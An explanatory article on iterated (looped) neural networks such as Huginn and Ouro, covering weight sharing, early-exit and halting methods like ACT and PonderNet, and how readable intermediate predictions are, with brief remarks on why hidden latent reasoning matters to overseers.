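# Early exit, adaptive computation and readable intermediate answers in iterated neural networks

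## What is an iterated network, and what can be read from it between steps?

An iterated neural network applies one block of layers several times to its own output, using the same weights each time. In an ordinary network, every input passes through every layer once, so an easy prediction takes as much computation as a hard one. In an iterated network, the number of passes is adjustable, and the network can stop early when more passes would add little. Each pass also produces an internal state, and one can try to read a provisional answer from it before the final one. Engineers care about early stopping because it may reduce computation. People who oversee AI systems care about reading intermediate answers because a language model that reasons in repeated internal passes may leave less of its reasoning in text that people can check.

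### From stacked layers to repeated ones

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors, one layer after another. Each layer first brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector (attention), then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at any point in this process is its hidden state. After the last layer, a readout converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

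Each layer in that stack has its own weights, so a deeper model is also a bigger one. An iterated network breaks the link. Its central equation is

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

where x is the input, h(t) is the hidden state after t steps, and f is the shared block of layers. One step is one application of f; papers also say loop, recurrence or iteration. Nothing in f depends on t, so the tenth step uses exactly the weights of the first. Ouro, a family of language models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, released, shows the effect in its plainest form. The smaller model has 24 layers and runs the whole stack four times, which gives 96 layers of computation for the storage cost of 24.

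The x inside the brackets means that the input enters again at every step. *Solve the Loop* (2026) distinguishes models that use the input only at the first step, such as Ouro, from models that use it at every step. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) argues for repeating the input by comparing the iteration to gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function by many small corrections. Each correction needs the data as well as the current estimate. If the data entered only at the start, the end point of a long iteration could depend only on where it began. Ouro works without repeating the input, but it runs only four steps.

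### The layout of Huginn

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that has become the standard example of this design. It has two input layers (the "prelude"), a core of four layers that repeats, and two output layers (the "coda"). The input layers run once and produce a representation of the text. The core starts from a random hidden state. At each step, an adapter concatenates the current state with the input representation and reduces the result to the width of a single state, which the four core layers then process. After the last step, the output layers turn the state into next-token probabilities.

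The core starts from a random state to push it to reach a similar final state from any starting point. Geiping and colleagues checked this by restarting the trained model from several initial states, and the states followed similar paths. They also drew the number of steps at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that one set of weights had to work at many depths. Later work uses the same layout. For example, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) keeps two input and two output layers and varies how many times the core between them repeats.

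Huginn runs 2 + 4t + 2 layers for each token, where t is the number of steps. At 32 steps it runs 132 layers, although it stores only eight. If it exits at step 8, it runs 36 layers, which is 73% fewer. The reduction in steps is slightly larger, at 75%, because the four outer layers run however many steps the model takes.

How much accuracy is lost by saving computation depends on the task. The accuracies below come from the final version of Geiping and colleagues' paper. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU is a set of exam questions; guessing scores 25% on both. The speeds come from a separate text-generation test of the same model, reported in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026).

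| Steps | Layers run | HellaSwag accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 43.5% | 23.4% | – |
| 8 | 36 | 58.5% | 25.3% | 726 |
| 16 | 68 | 64.7% | 31.3% | 380 |
| 32 | 132 | 65.2% | 31.4% | 201 |

Cutting the number of steps from 32 to 16 barely lowers the score on either test. Cutting it to 8 lowers the HellaSwag score by seven points and the MMLU score to chance. Running 36 layers instead of 132, a 3.7-fold reduction, makes the model 3.6 times faster. The speedup is nearly proportional in this easy case, where every token gets the same number of steps.

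Repeating a block does not guarantee better predictions. In one of the failed training runs that Geiping and colleagues describe, the block learned early to ignore the state from the previous step, so the model predicted text equally well with one step or 32. They had to change the normalisation and lower the learning rate before extra steps began to help.

### The intermediate answer and the state behind it

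Applying the readout before the last step gives an intermediate answer:

y(t) = readout(h(t))

The readout is the projection onto the vocabulary in Ouro, and the two output layers plus that projection in Huginn. For a language model, y(t) is the set of probabilities at step t for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It contains no draft of the text after that token. In a network that fills in a whole Sudoku grid at once, y(t) is a complete grid.

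Taking an intermediate answer saves computation only if the model skips the later steps. Le and colleagues cite an examination of Ouro's released code, which found that the exit threshold only selects which step's prediction to return and that the model still runs all the remaining steps.

The hidden state is distinct from the answer. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers for each token, and taking the top prediction reduces them to one choice from a vocabulary of 65,536, so very different states can share a top prediction. When Geiping and colleagues tracked the states from step to step, they found that many settled at a fixed point, a state that a further step leaves unchanged. But the state for the digit 3 in a word problem about a three-egg omelette orbited, and the state for the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could perhaps use to count its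 steps. Someone who saw only the top token at each step would miss these movements, and might see the same token throughout.

The decoded tokens depend on both the state and the decoder, and some pairings of the two produce nonsense. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) * 2 and decoded the state after the fourth core layer in two ways. When they used the model's own output layers, the top tokens in one example were the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. When they skipped those layers and applied only the final projection, a technique close to the "logit lens", the same state yielded "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse". After the first core layer, the final projection alone gave digits, while the output layers gave words like "answer" and "clarification".

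### Why every step can have a readout, and why it needs testing

Weight sharing makes it natural to want a readout at every step. The core has to accept its own output, so h(8) must have the same form as h(32), and any output layers that accept one can accept the other. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the same language-model head gives a next-token distribution at any depth. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro to make a prediction through the head at every step, with a separate term in the training loss for each prediction.

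The middle layers of an ordinary transformer are harder to read, because each layer has its own weights and training scores only the last layer's output. Applying the model's final readout to its middle layers still works to a degree. *SOLO* (2026) compares this method, at 1.3 billion parameters, with exits from a non-looped model whose training scored predictions at several depths. The trained exits matched the ordinary model's final top prediction 71 to 75% of the time, compared with 16 to 51% for the untrained readouts.

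Sharing weights does not remove this gap by itself. The cleanest evidence comes from *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026), which trained looped models of several sizes in two ways. One group learned to predict from a weighted mixture of the states from all eight steps, while the other was scored on each step's prediction separately. Wu and colleagues then ran all eight steps in both groups but gave the output layers only the last state. The models trained on mixtures got worse by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For comparison, their smallest model, with 140 million parameters, and their largest, with 1.3 billion, differ by 0.24. The models trained with separate scoring did not get worse. Both groups shared weights across steps in the same way, so the difference comes from what the output layers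 were trained to read.

Huginn falls between these cases. Its training scored only the last step of each run, but the number of steps was random, so the output layers were trained on states from many depths, though on few from very short runs. The finished model does produce a prediction after a single step, but the prediction is nearly worthless. At that point the model scores 29% on HellaSwag and solves none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

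Training a network to give readable answers early may reduce accuracy at the final step. Le and colleagues describe an experiment on a version of Google's Gemma model that runs a shared block twice. Increasing the weight of the first exit in the training loss from 0.01 to 0.05 raised accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% at that exit and from 52.4% to 52.6% at the final one. At a weight of 0.30, accuracy reached 48.5% at the first exit but fell to 52.2% at the final one. This drop is small, but the model runs for only two steps.

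A forced exit directly tests whether intermediate answers are any good by stopping every input at step t, scoring the predictions, and repeating this for each t. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) uses this test to distinguish a bad rule for choosing when to stop from a lack of useful intermediate states, since the two faults look alike from outside.

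### Stopping per input, stopping per token, and writing things down

A network can use the same number of steps for a whole input or choose a number for each token. With a single number, a user might run Huginn at 8 steps for a simple request and at 32 for a mathematics problem. With per-token stopping, a predictable "of" might get five steps and the next digit of a sum thirty. Per-token stopping seems more efficient, since most text mixes easy and hard predictions, but it complicates attention. At its twentieth step, a token normally attends to what earlier tokens computed at their twentieth step, and a token that stopped at the fifth has no entry for that step. Huginn uses that token's deepest available entry instead. Mixture-of-Recursions, another looped design in Le and colleagues' survey, lets a token attend only to tokens that reached the same depth.

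Extra steps also differ from a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out as text before its answer. Both spend more computation on a problem, but a chain of thought does so by producing more tokens, each of which passes through the readout, becomes a definite word and returns to the model as input. Extra steps happen before a token appears and add no text. Geiping and colleagues consider this an advantage, because forcing all reasoning through single words seems wasteful to them and some kinds of reasoning may not be expressible in words. A human overseer, however, benefits from having the words to read.

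Looping and written reasoning can work together, but in Huginn they are far from interchangeable. When Lu and colleagues instructed the model to answer GSM8K problems without written reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% at 4 steps to 4.9% at 32. With written reasoning it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Looping also does not imply that a model's reasoning is hidden. A looped model can write out its reasoning in full, and a company can withhold the written reasoning of a model without loops. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, separated the question of whether a model loops from whether its reasoning is hidden, after rumours about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had confused the two.

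### Three families

Recurrent networks with halting units are the oldest of the three families relevant here. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a hidden state along. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let such a network take several steps on one element before moving to the next, and a small trained halting unit set the number of steps. The small test problems were the parity of binary vectors, logic operations, addition and sorting. When predicting ordinary text character by character, the network took more steps at transitions that are hard to predict, such as the spaces between words.

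Looped language models such as Huginn and Ouro apply the idea to transformers at a much larger scale. Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens and Ouro on 7.7 trillion. Their intermediate answers are next-token predictions, and the number of steps before stopping can vary from token to token.

The third family consists of small networks for solving Sudoku grids, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 has 27 million parameters. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) derived from it the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million or fewer. These networks produce the whole solution at once and revise it over as many as 16 rounds, so any decision to stop applies to the whole puzzle. They also divide the hidden state into two parts, y and z. The first, y, is the current proposed solution, which the readout can turn into a filled-in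 grid at any round. The second, z, carries the working from one round to the next, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found on a Sudoku example that decoding it does not give a solution.

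## How can a network learn when to stop?

Gradient descent trains a network through small changes to its weights, but the number of steps is hard to learn this way because it is a whole number. If a network takes three steps on some input, a small change to its weights nearly always leaves the count at three, so training gets no signal that two steps might have been enough. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces the idea of a halting neuron to Schmidhuber in 2012. That neuron ended the computation when its activation crossed a threshold. As Graves noted, no gradient reached the halting time, so training could not make it earlier or later to reduce errors in the output.

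### Adaptive Computation Time

Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which Graves published in 2016, turns the choice between stopping and continuing into a set of adjustable weights. The network gains one extra output, the halting unit. After each step n on the current input, this unit computes a halting value

λ(n) = σ(w · h(n) + b)

where h(n) is the hidden state after n steps, w and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The network keeps a running sum of the halting values and stops at the first step, N, where the sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without it every input would need at least two steps, since a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

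Each halting value then serves as the weight of its step in the final answer, except that the last step gets the remainder

R = 1 − (λ(1) + … + λ(N − 1))

which makes the weights sum to one. The network outputs the weighted average of the answers from all N steps. It averages the hidden states with the same weights and carries the result to the next element of the sequence.

If the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running sum goes 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, so the network stops at step 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the network is estimating the probability that a number is odd, and the three steps give 90%, 60% and 10%, the output is 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.02, or 59%.

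Nothing so far discourages long runs, and Graves observed that an unconstrained network tends to take as many steps as it can. ACT therefore adds a ponder cost to the training loss:

ρ = N + R
total loss = prediction loss + τ × (sum of ρ over the sequence)

The ponder cost in the example is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the weight τ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a step relative to a prediction error. The ponder cost includes R because N is a whole number and has no useful gradient. Raising λ(1) or λ(2) by 0.01 lowers R by 0.01, so the penalty pushes the early halting values up until their sum crosses the threshold one step sooner. The prediction loss pushes them back down when the last step's answer is better than the earlier ones.

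Graves added two safeguards for the start of training, before the halting unit has learned when to stop. The bias b starts at 1, which puts the halting values near 0.73 and ends most runs after about two steps. A hard limit, usually 100 steps, stops any run that would go on longer.

### Graves's experiments

ACT gave the clearest gains on parity. Each input was a vector of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the task was to tell whether the number of ones was odd. A small recurrent network without ACT got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT, and with τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero numbers in the input.

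On the logic task, each input vector listed up to ten logic gates to apply one after another. ACT reduced the error rate from about 20% to almost zero, but the number of steps matched the difficulty less closely here. Some networks took more than ten steps on inputs with a single gate, the easiest kind. The match was closest on addition. Every ACT network solved the task, and those that used the fewest steps took about one more for each additional digit, as a person does in long addition. On sorting up to 15 numbers, ACT halved the error from around 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT.

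ACT hardly changed the error rate when networks predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, but Graves was interested in where they used more computation. They took extra steps at spaces and even more at commas and full stops, but none at the ID numbers in the page markup. Those digits are very hard to predict, and more computation cannot help. In this experiment, the number of steps therefore followed how much the network could gain from more steps, rather than how uncertain it was.

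### Where ACT falls short

There is no obvious value for τ, because prediction errors and steps have no common unit. Graves suggested that someone who knew the financial cost of both could calculate τ. Without those figures, he searched over a grid, training 20 networks at each value. On the logic task, a high τ reduced the networks to one step, making them identical to networks without ACT. At low values, run times varied widely between networks, even among those that solved the task.

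The ponder cost can also jump when a halting value changes slightly. If a network's first halting value is 0.3 and its second is 0.68, their sum of 0.98 is just below the threshold, so a third step runs and the cost is 3.02. If the second value is 0.70 instead, the network stops at step 2 with a remainder of 0.7, and the cost is 2.7. Raising one halting value by 0.02 therefore lowers the cost by 0.32. The gradient does not reflect this drop, because Graves's method treats the number of steps, N, as fixed when computing it. An early version of the paper described the cost as smooth. The final version credits several readers, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, with the correction.

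The averaging matters most to anyone who wants to read intermediate answers. In the worked example, no step gave a probability of 59%. Averaging hidden states makes sense only if mixing two states also mixes the properties they encode. Graves defended this assumption partly by arguing that training tends to concentrate the weight on a single step. That did not happen in the image classifiers that Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov trained with ACT in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017). When they replaced the average with the output of the first step whose halting value exceeded 0.5, accuracy fell by at least 5%. ACT trains the network on the average, so no single step has to give the right answer. In 2026, Wu, Heo and Tan trained looped models on mixtures of states, and these models also predicted text worse from the last state alone.

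### A fixed number of repeats

ACT lets a recurrent network take more than one step per input and lets the number of steps vary between inputs. Graves's comparison networks did neither, so his results could not separate the effects of the two changes. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a control network that takes the same number of steps on every input and returns the last state without averaging. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy. The table gives some of their results on two of Graves's tasks. Networks that took a single step solved neither task.

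| Task | Method | Average steps per input | Training updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ACT, τ = 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Fixed | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT, τ = 0.01 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | ACT, τ = 0.001 | 11.91 | not solved |
| Addition | Fixed | 2 | not solved |
| Addition | Fixed | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Fixed | 5 | 514,000 |

The fixed network matched ACT on both tasks and learned faster at the best settings. It needed fewer steps than ACT on addition, though on parity ACT averaged slightly under the fixed network's two. So on these tasks, most of the gain that Graves reported seems to have come from taking extra steps, and little from choosing how many. If two steps are enough to compute the parity of any vector from 1 to 64 bits, then the steady growth in steps in Graves's graphs came from the solutions his networks happened to learn, not from the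 task itself.

The experiment is small, and the training times look noisy, since three fixed repeats took about twice as long to learn parity as two or five did. Someone also has to pick the number of repeats for each task, because too few fail on addition and too many made training unstable. Fojo and colleagues reply that τ also needs tuning for each task and is harder to interpret. The result doesn't show that adaptive stopping is useless for saving computation, because two or three steps were enough for every task tested, which left hardly any computation to save.

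### Halting at every position: the Universal Transformer

Graves designed ACT for networks that read a sequence one element at a time, so each element could take its steps before the next one arrived. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and each position keeps drawing on the others through attention. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) adapted ACT to this setting. The model applies one shared block to every position repeatedly, and each position has its own halting values and running sum. When a position halts, the network copies its state forward unchanged so that positions still running can attend to it. The process ends when all positions have halted or the model reaches its maximum number of steps. Huginn uses the same idea for tokens that stop early.

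Dehghani and colleagues examined the step counts on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short artificial stories. The network took an average of 2.3 steps per position on questions that depend on one fact in the story, 3.1 on those that depend on two, and 3.8 on those that depend on three. The averages rise with the number of facts, as expected, but the spread is wide (a standard deviation of 2.2 steps in the three-fact case). Part of that spread arises because the three-fact stories are longer and contain more irrelevant sentences, so many of their positions halted after one or two steps.

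Like Fojo and colleagues, Dehghani and colleagues compared halting with a fixed number of steps. They used LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from several sentences of context. The halting model averaged 8.2 steps and reached a perplexity of 142 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Models with a fixed 6, 8 and 9 steps reached 319, 202 and 239, so extra steps cannot explain the advantage. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, because it rewards the model for spending fewer steps on some words. The halting model predicted the right word only slightly more often, 19% of the time against 17 to 18% for the others, so the benefit lay mostly in giving the right word a higher probability when it was not the top choice. In machine translation, halting made the results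 slightly worse.

The evidence from this period is therefore mixed. Some designers kept the shared layers but dropped learned halting. For example, ALBERT, a compact language model that reuses one layer's weights throughout, always runs to its full depth.

### Turning halting values into probabilities

The Universal Transformer left ACT's running sum and its cost as they were. The repair to both begins with a different reading of the halting value. Let λ(n) be the probability of stopping at step n, given that the network has not stopped before. To stop at step n, the network must pass through all the earlier steps and then halt, so the probability of stopping there is

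p(n) = λ(n) ∏ (1 − λ(j)), with the product running over j = 1, …, n − 1

These probabilities form the exit distribution. For the halting values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. That leaves 0.21 for later steps, or for step 3 if the network has to end there. For the same halting values, ACT gave the three steps weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected number of steps under the exit distribution is the sum of n × p(n), which changes smoothly with every halting value.

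Graves mentions this formula in a footnote and explains why he rejected it. Networks that he trained to minimise the expected number of steps learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold, keep the following ones at zero, and halt many steps later. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 10, for instance, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network has run ten. The last step carries only 2% of the weight in the average, but the network can produce numbers at that step large enough to dominate the average.

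The loophole exists because the output is an average. Figurnov and colleagues closed it with Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time, which treats the number of steps as a random variable with the exit distribution above and outputs only the result of the chosen step. A prior that favours short runs replaces the ponder cost. This prior is a geometric distribution, in which each further step is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, and it is equivalent to a penalty of τ per expected step.

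A random choice blocks the gradient just as a whole number does. The standard remedy, REINFORCE, tries out choices and reinforces those that lead to low error, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Figurnov and colleagues trained with softened choices, which are random numbers between 0 and 1 that are usually close to one end. They tested the method on residual networks for classifying small photographs, with a separate step count for each of 1,344 positions across the network's three blocks. With REINFORCE, the gradients were about a hundred times more variable than with softened choices, and the network didn't reach a competitive accuracy. The softened version trained well, and afterwards the network could simply stop at the first step whose halting value exceeded 0.5 and output that step's answer.

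For the same amount of computation, accuracy was about the same as ACT's. The improvements were a smooth objective and an answer that belongs to a definite step. The experiment used residual networks, which have separate weights in every layer, so it tested the halting rule on ordinary depth rather than on an iterated network.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the exit distribution and found a simpler way to train it. ACT averages the answers and scores the average. PonderNet scores the answer at each step separately and averages the scores:

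L = Σ p(n) × ℓ(y, y(n)) + β × KL(p ‖ g)

Here y is the correct answer, y(n) is the intermediate answer after n steps, and ℓ is the prediction loss. The first term is the expected loss, which is the average loss if the network stopped at random according to p. Training doesn't need softened choices, because it runs the network through many steps and computes every term in the sum. The trick from Graves's footnote no longer works either, because a wrong answer at step 1 with a 98% exit probability contributes 98% of its loss, however large the numbers at step 10 are.

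This change also makes intermediate answers worth reading, because the network is trained to answer well at any step where it might stop. Steps with a low exit probability still get little training.

The second term keeps the exit distribution close to a chosen prior g. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. The prior is again geometric:

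g(n) = λₚ (1 − λₚ)^(n − 1)

The prior's average is 1/λₚ steps, so λₚ = 0.2 corresponds to five steps and gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. The penalty discourages runs much longer than expected under the prior. It also keeps some probability on every step, so training continues to explore different stopping points. Both λₚ and β still have to be set, but λₚ at least is easy to interpret, and the penalty is in the same units as the usual prediction loss.

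After training, the network runs one step at a time and halts at step n with probability λ(n), so the same input can get different numbers of steps on different runs.

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on Graves's parity task, using the same small recurrent network. On 64-element vectors, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It was also much less sensitive to its settings, failing only at 0.9 across a range of values for λₚ. At that value, the prior average is barely more than one step. With a prior average of ten steps, PonderNet settled at about three. ACT solved the task at only a few values of τ, and even there the results varied greatly between training runs.

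A harder version tested whether the networks had learned a procedure that also works on longer problems. The networks trained on 96-element vectors with 1 to 48 non-zero elements, then were tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its average number of steps to five, while ACT scored no better than chance.

This is stronger evidence for adaptive stopping than anything in the 2016 experiments, because the network took more steps on inputs harder than any it had trained on. However, Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet only with ACT and a plain recurrent network, not with a network that always took five steps. Given the result of Fojo and colleagues, a fixed number of steps is the obvious rival explanation for the high accuracy.

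Banino and colleagues put PonderNet into the Universal Transformer's architecture and tested it on bAbI. PonderNet and the Universal Transformer with ACT both solved all 20 tasks, with average errors of 0.15% and 0.29%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Banino and colleagues report that PonderNet used 1,658 steps and the ACT version used 10,161.

### What survives in the models of 2025 and 2026

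The exit distribution has become the common starting point. Ouro's gate uses it with the expected loss, but Zhu and colleagues replaced the geometric prior with a uniform one, which favours no depth in advance. They also replaced random stopping with a threshold on the cumulative exit probability. This rule comes from PALBERT, an extension of ALBERT that restored halting, and it brings back something like ACT's running sum. With halting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the cumulative probabilities are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.79, so a threshold of 0.6 always stops the network at step 2.

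*CHASE* (2026) adds a similar gate to looped state-space models, a family of language models related to recurrent networks. It too combines an expected loss with a term that rewards a spread-out exit distribution. Its gate starts with a bias of −2, which gives an initial halting value of about 0.12 and leaves most of the probability on the later, more accurate steps. Graves instead used a starting bias of 1 to keep early runs short. Direct penalties on steps are also still in use. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) lists AdaPonderLM, a 2026 model whose gates train with a ponder penalty.

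How to train the gate is less settled than the formula. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. They counted a sum as correct if the model had the right answer at any step, up to a limit slightly above the number of digits. A PonderNet-style model averaged 29.4% correct, with a standard deviation of 15.1 percentage points between training runs. A model trained with a fixed 20 steps did better, averaging 34.2% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

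RL-Halting, Kuo and colleagues' own method, reached 45.0% and 2.7 points with the same exit formula. It samples one stopping step for each example, trains the network only on its answer at that step, and adjusts the gate with REINFORCE. On a sequence-copying task, it scored 43.2%, below the 68.7% of a model that took as many steps as the input had symbols. The models were small and the tasks artificial, and Kuo and colleagues aimed for reliable answers on long inputs and did not try to save computation.

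Popescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the expected loss. Because p(n) multiplies the loss at step n, the gate that controls stopping also determines how much training each step receives. If the gate gives a step little probability early in training, that step's answers stay poor, and a better stopping rule added later cannot improve them. Like Pagadala, they compare learned gates with other stopping rules, including a fixed number of steps, a control that Graves's experiments lacked.

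## Can the stopping point be found without training a gate?

A stopping rule can use signals that an iterated network already produces instead of a trained halting gate. As the network runs, its hidden states usually change less from step to step, its predictions settle, and one token becomes clearly more probable than the rest. The rule can compute a measure from these signals after each step and stop the run when that measure crosses a threshold. The rule has no weights to train, so engineers can add it to a finished model. They still have to choose the threshold, and any such measure can cross it too early or too late.

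### Stopping when little changes

The simplest rule measures how far the hidden state moved in the last step:

stop when ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖ < c

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and c is the threshold. The check takes little computation, but the right threshold depends on the scale of the states, and a small step does not mean that the state is close to its limit. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, a step of length 0.01 leaves a distance of about 1. The rule may also never trigger for a state that orbits, like the one for the digit 3 in Huginn, because its steps can stay similar in length long after its prediction has settled.

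Geiping and colleagues chose a rule for Huginn that compares predictions instead of states:

stop when KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) < 0.0005

Here p(t) is the set of next-token probabilities after step t, and KL is the same measure of divergence as in PonderNet's training loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence this small means no token's probability changed by more than about 1.6 percentage points in that step. The rule doesn't detect changes in the state that don't affect the output, so an orbiting state can satisfy it.

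Small changes can add up over the steps that an early exit skips. Ten more steps that each moved one point from the leading token to its rival would close a 20-point gap. The prediction can also stay nearly the same while the network is still computing the answer. Suppose a network needs six steps to add two numbers, and its readout gives a default guess until the sum is ready. The prediction hardly changes between steps 2 and 3, so the rule stops the run and returns the default guess.

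The comparison also adds computation, because Huginn's probabilities come from its two output layers, which must now run after every step. Stopping at step t therefore means running 2 + 6t layers, compared with 132 for a plain run of 32 steps, so an early exit saves layers only if it comes by step 21.

### Stopping when the prediction is confident

Confidence rules need only the current prediction. Popescu and colleagues test three of them:

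- top probability: stop when the largest value in p(t) is above c
- entropy: stop when −Σ p(t, k) log p(t, k), summed over all tokens k, is below c
- margin: stop when the gap between the two highest logits is above c (logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities)

These rules can stop a network after one step, whereas a rule that measures change needs at least two. Their weakness is that they can stop it at a confident wrong answer. A network that assigns 97% probability to the wrong token at step 2 will stop there, even if step 5 would have corrected it.

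Confidence rules also waste steps when the next token is inherently uncertain. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and 0.69 for two equally likely tokens. When two words are equally likely to come next, even a perfect model's entropy stays at 0.69, and a threshold below that makes the model run to its maximum depth without improving the prediction. Graves's ACT network learned to avoid this waste, since it took no extra steps on the unpredictable ID numbers in Wikipedia's markup. A rule based on change would avoid it too, because the prediction soon stops changing even though it remains uncertain.

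The model card for Huginn, tomg-group-umd's *Huginn-0125*, lists four exit rules that users can choose from, based on changes in entropy, changes in the hidden state, KL divergence, and whether the top token stays the same. It recommends the last for conservative exits.

### Stopping when the steps stop changing

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose a rule that compares each step with the one before. If Δ(t) = h(t) − h(t−1) is the movement in step t, the rule is

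stop when ‖Δ(t) − Δ(t−1)‖ < c at two steps in a row

Pappone and colleagues call this quantity the acceleration. In their model, the steps shrank quickly over the first five to ten repetitions, but each step pointed in a somewhat different direction from the last, so the state followed a kind of spiral. They argue that step length can level off on such a path while the direction is still changing, so a rule based on length alone would be unreliable.

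The rules were tested on a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The model has three separate loops, which repeat layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. With the acceleration rule, raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, and perplexity hardly changed. The KL rule also preserved perplexity but was slower. The step-length rule was fast, but perplexity rose once the threshold passed 0.001 and rose sharply at 0.01.

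The speed advantage over KL is easy to explain, because the acceleration rule never has to compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The advantage over step length is less clear. Two successive steps of equal length s, at an angle φ to each other, differ by a vector of length

s √(2 − 2 cos φ)

Pappone and colleagues report cosines of about 0.5 to 0.65 between consecutive steps late in training. On a steady spiral, this makes the acceleration about 0.84 to 1 times the step size, so the two level off together. The acceleration rule also has to pass its threshold twice in a row, so it may preserve quality partly by stopping later. Comparing the two rules at equal speed, rather than at equal thresholds, would show how much of the preserved quality comes from stopping later.

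The acceleration rule would also fail when a state moves steadily in one direction, because such a state has zero acceleration and the rule would stop the iteration while the state is still moving. Huginn's state for the word "wrong" drifts in roughly this way. The spiral may be common in Pappone and colleagues' small model but less common in other models, and their measurements are averages over tokens.

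### Why Huginn can stop at many depths

Huginn's answers are usable at many depths because it was trained with a random number of steps. To set the number for each run, Geiping and colleagues drew a rate from a log-normal distribution with mean 32, drew a whole number from a Poisson distribution with that rate, and added one. About half of these runs have 29 steps or fewer, and roughly 19 in 20 have between 10 and 80.

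The core block doesn't receive the step number, so it has no information about whether the current step is the last. Training therefore favours states that the output layers can use immediately and that later steps can still improve. When Geiping and colleagues gave the block the step number as an extra input, the models failed at depths greater than those used in training.

Huginn's developers also sent gradients back through only the last eight steps of each run, mainly to save memory. Those eight steps fall at a different point in each run, so the block is trained to improve states that have already been through different numbers of steps. That may be why Huginn tolerates unusually long runs. According to the model card, benchmark scores improve up to about 64 steps, and more steps generally do no harm.

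Per-token exits differ even more from the training conditions, because all tokens in a training sequence ran for the same number of steps. Without retraining, Huginn can still use the attention entries of tokens that stopped early, because the same weights produce the entries at every step, which makes them compatible.

### What the exits cost Huginn

Geiping and colleagues tried the KL rule on the first 50 questions from each of several MMLU subjects, posed as open-ended chat. The model took about 3.5 more steps per token on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Starting each token from the previous token's final state, instead of a random one, saved another one or two steps.

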